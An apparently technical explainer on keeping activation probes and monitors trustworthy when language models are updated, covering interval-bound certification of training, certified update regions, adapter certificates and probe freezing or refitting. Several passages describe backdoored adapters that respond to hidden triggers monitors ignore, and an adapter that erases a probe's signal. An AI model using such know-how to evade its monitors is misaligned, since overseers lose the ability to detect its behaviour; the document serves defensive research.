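A model with one weight, θ, shows how the intervals behave. It predicts a label y as θx, and its loss on an example is ½(θx − y)². All four training examples have x = 1 and y = 1, so each has a gradient of θ − 1. An adversary can change one label by up to 0.4, which shifts the average gradient by up to 0.1. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5.

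| Step | Values θ can really reach | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.675 to 0.825 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 10 | a range 0.2 wide | a range 11.3 wide |

In real training, a weight that is too high has a higher gradient, which pulls it back down. The interval calculation loses this connection and combines the lowest weight with the gradient of the highest weight, so updates that should narrow the range widen it.

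This happens in every network that the method analyzes with intervals. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), which describes a related method, points out that subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the weight intervals grow at every training step. Shorter training therefore gives tighter guarantees.

The bounds are also looser because the adversary in step 4 can choose a different set of n examples for each weight, which no real adversary can do. They tend to weaken exponentially with the network's depth and are especially loose for the usual multi-class loss function. Sosnin and colleagues often had to use larger batches or fewer passes through the data than normal to get a useful guarantee. Larger batches help because they dilute the n altered examples.

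### Small models and short training runs

Sosnin and colleagues certified four kinds of training run. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Task | What they trained | Batch size | Epochs | Seconds per step, with and without bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | a small network | 10,000 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.12 |
| Recognizing digits | a classifier on 32 summary features | 60,000 | 3 | 1.6 and 1.1 |
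| Detecting disease in retinal scans | the last part of a small image network | 6,000 | 2 | 0.96 and 0.10 |
| Predicting a car's steering angle | the last layers of a driving network | 10,000 | 2 | 53 and 42 |

The extra computing time was modest except for the retinal scans, where each step took almost ten times as long. But the training runs were unusual. For the digits, one batch held the entire training set, so three epochs meant only three updates.

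In the retinal task, each batch included 3,000 scans of a rare condition, some of which an adversary could mislabel. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until the adversary could mislabel about 600 of those scans. In the digit task, an older method gave better guarantees at every level of tampering. It trains 3,000 separate models on different parts of the data and has them vote, so its guarantee applies to the vote rather than to an ordinary model.

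FullCert covers a different kind of tampering, in which an attacker may slightly change every training example and the input that the finished model classifies. When Lorenz and colleagues trained from scratch, they could guarantee correct answers for 75% of test points in a two-dimensional toy problem and 60% of images in a task that involved telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy in both.

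The permitted changes were at most 0.001 per coordinate in the toy problem and 0.0001 per pixel for the digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one gray level in an ordinary image is about 39 times that pixel limit. For a two-layer network on the toy problem, the certified share fell from 84% to 37% when the limit on changes rose from 0.0001 to 0.1. Training with bounds took 5 to 15 times as long as ordinary training, partly because the software was less optimized.

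### Altered data and altered objectives

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the removal and replacement of training examples. It also describes alternatives to intervals that are tighter but take much more computation. The analysis assumes that the starting weights, the order of the data, the loss function and settings such as the learning rate stay the same. The guarantee therefore covers a bounded change to the data in one planned training run, but not a change of objective.

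When a developer trains a model against its probe, the planned loss includes a penalty on the probe's score, so the planned run might itself defeat the probe without any tampering. A check over the final intervals would then correctly fail, but testing the trained model would reveal the same problem with less computation. If nobody can alter any data, all the intervals have zero width and the method reproduces ordinary training.

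*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) uses abstract gradient training to bound how much worse a classifier does on new examples than on its training examples. If replacing any one training example would barely change a classifier's losses, this gap must be small on average. The paper bounds that change for the actual training set and for others that differ from it in k examples, giving less weight to sets that differ more. At the default setting and 95% confidence, a correction for having seen only one training set multiplies the result by about 3.9.

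They tested the method on classifiers that detect hate speech from the embeddings of small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These classifiers closely resemble probes. The bounds were much tighter than earlier ones with the same level of rigour, but they loosen with more training steps or more layers. The bounds also limit only the average gap over possible training sets, for new texts from the same source as the training texts. An attacker's prompts don't come from that source, and an update to the language model would change the embeddings.

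### Keeping updates inside a certified region

Abstract gradient training bounds where a planned run could end up. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead finds a safe region of weights first, then forces training to stay there. The developer states a requirement, such as 90% accuracy on a set of labeled examples. An optimizer then searches for a large box around the current weights in which interval bounds prove that every model meets the requirement. Each later update can use any data and objective, as long as the developer then moves every weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge. *SafeAdapt* (2026) does the same for reinforcement learning policies.

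The requirement could be that a frozen probe still flags 95% of a set of harmful texts. The guarantee would hold even if training penalized the probe's score, so this method suits the problem better than a bound on altered data does.

Finding a box with enough room for useful training is difficult. In the one-layer example, a box that lets every entry of W move by the same amount could extend only 0.000015 in each direction. Giving some weights more room than others helps, but the largest box isn't necessarily the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network on one pair of digits and then another. Average accuracy on the second pair was 20% when they chose the box only for its size, and 73% when they used a sample of the future data to decide which weights to give more room.

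Depth is again a problem because uncertainty in an early layer spreads through all the later ones. The box therefore leaves early layers little room to change, and in a deep network they may be effectively frozen. Only the weights in the layers below a probe affect it. In the language-model tests, the researchers certified only a linear classifier on fixed embeddings. It kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on its original hate-speech data while it learned from other datasets, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy on the new data.

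The requirement also applies only to an average over labeled examples, so an updated probe could miss texts that the earlier probe caught, as long as the average stayed acceptable. Extending the guarantee to new texts from the same source requires a margin for sampling error, which is 4.8 percentage points with 1,000 held-out examples and 99% confidence.

### An adapter that reads only what a monitor reads

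A proof can also restrict what an update responds to rather than how large it is. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, September 2026) considers a company that downloads a LoRA adapter from a publisher it doesn't trust. The adapter might respond to a hidden signal in directions that the company's monitor ignores.

In the adapter's product BA, A determines which input directions the adapter reads and B determines what it writes. Let the rows of a matrix M be the directions the monitor reads. If A = CM for some matrix C, then any signal δ that the monitor can't detect (Mδ = 0) also has no effect on the adapter's output, because BAδ = BCMδ = 0.

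In the two-entry example, a probe with w = (3, 4) can't detect the signal (4, −3), and neither can an adapter with A = (6, 8), since 24 − 24 = 0. An adapter with A = (1, 0) does detect it, with a value of 4, but no C can turn (3, 4) into (1, 0). The publisher can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that A = CM without revealing A. For all 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2, the proof took 555 seconds to produce and 4.1 seconds to check.

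The proof bounds how far a hidden signal can shift a linear readout, such as the score of a possible next token. Since the adapter doesn't respond to the signal, the signal can shift a readout only through the original model, whose weights are public, so anyone can compute the bound. In one GPT-2 example, a hidden signal of length 1 could move the output of the affected part of the attention layer by up to 6.1. Monitoring 160 more directions reduced this to 1.8. The bound doesn't apply to signals that the monitor can read.

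Dahlem and Vieira built an adapter in which a hidden signal shifted one token's score by 31 times the score's natural variation. This adapter failed certification, and restricting what it could read removed the effect. Adapters that could read only a quarter of the directions in the residual stream still achieved 98–99% of the usual improvement on instruction-following data. However, the usefulness tests all used one model with half a billion parameters, and the certificate covers only the value matrices in the attention layers.

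Dahlem and Vieira do not claim that a certified adapter behaves safely. They built one that passed every check but responded seven times more strongly to a trigger prompt than to other prompts. The monitor's directions carried enough information for the adapter to recognize the trigger, and nothing restricted what the adapter wrote in response.

The certificate can't protect a frozen probe, because the adapter can write anything to the residual stream. For example, an adapter could add −w(w·h)/‖w‖². It reads only the direction w, so it meets the condition A = CM for a monitor that reads w. But it deletes the component of h along w, so the probe in the running example would again give every text a score of 0.

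### Freezing the weights

A developer who leaves the model unchanged after fitting the probe does not need these proofs. Every activation and certified radius then stays the same, apart from small rounding differences. The threshold also keeps its error rates as long as the traffic stays similar.

Freezing prevents the developer from improving the model or training away a newly discovered fault. It also preserves the probe's original mistakes, including any caused by a poor representation from earlier training.

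Freezing only part of the model costs less. An activation depends on the token embeddings and the layers up to the point where the probe reads, so a developer can keep those fixed and train the layers above. The probe's score on any given text then can't change, whatever the training objective. Even a penalty on the score would have no gradient with respect to the trainable weights for a fixed text. (Some models use one matrix for both the token embeddings and the output, and the developer would have to keep that matrix fixed too.)

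Partial freezing still allows the model's behaviour to change. The upper layers could learn to comply with a request that the model used to refuse, or to respond to information that the probe ignores. This is not a problem for a probe that detects harmful requests, because the request is just as harmful as before. But a probe that predicts what the model is about to do could become inaccurate, because its score stays the same while the model's response changes.

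### Refitting and recertifying

Alternatively, the developer can allow updates and replace the probe after each one. The developer refits the probe on the labeled texts, resets its threshold and tests it on texts not used for fitting. Calculating new certificates for a linear probe takes almost no compute. Realignment needs no labels, but the developer must still calculate new radii and check the threshold.

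If the developer refits and recertifies the probe before releasing an update, the certificates describe the model in use, but they don't limit what the next update will do. The developer can hold back an update if the refit probe fails its test, but that decision depends on the test result rather than the certificates.

Both policies depend on the labels. Suppose a developer sets w to the average activation on 1,000 harmful texts minus the average on 1,000 harmless ones, and ten texts in each group have the wrong label. If the errors are random, they shrink w by about 2% and hardly change its direction. If every activation has length 50, the worst possible errors could move w by a distance of 2, its entire length in the running example. That worst case is very pessimistic because it requires activations that point in opposite directions. But errors with a common cause, such as a misunderstanding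 of one kind of request, can distort w more than random ones.

Abstract gradient training could provide a more careful bound for a probe that the developer fits by gradient descent. A linear probe has only one layer, so the bound would avoid the looseness that comes from depth. It would prove that the probe's verdict on a text stays the same if up to n labels in each batch are wrong. The proof wouldn't cover a kind of harm missing from the labeled texts unless the developer allowed for added or replaced examples. Even then, it would show only that such examples couldn't change the verdict, which doesn't help if the verdict is wrong.

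Some labels can also become wrong when the model is updated. A label such as "the model is about to defect" describes what one version of the model did, and the new version may respond differently to the same text. Someone has to observe the new version's behaviour and relabel the text before refitting the probe. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model receives it, so the developer can reuse its label.
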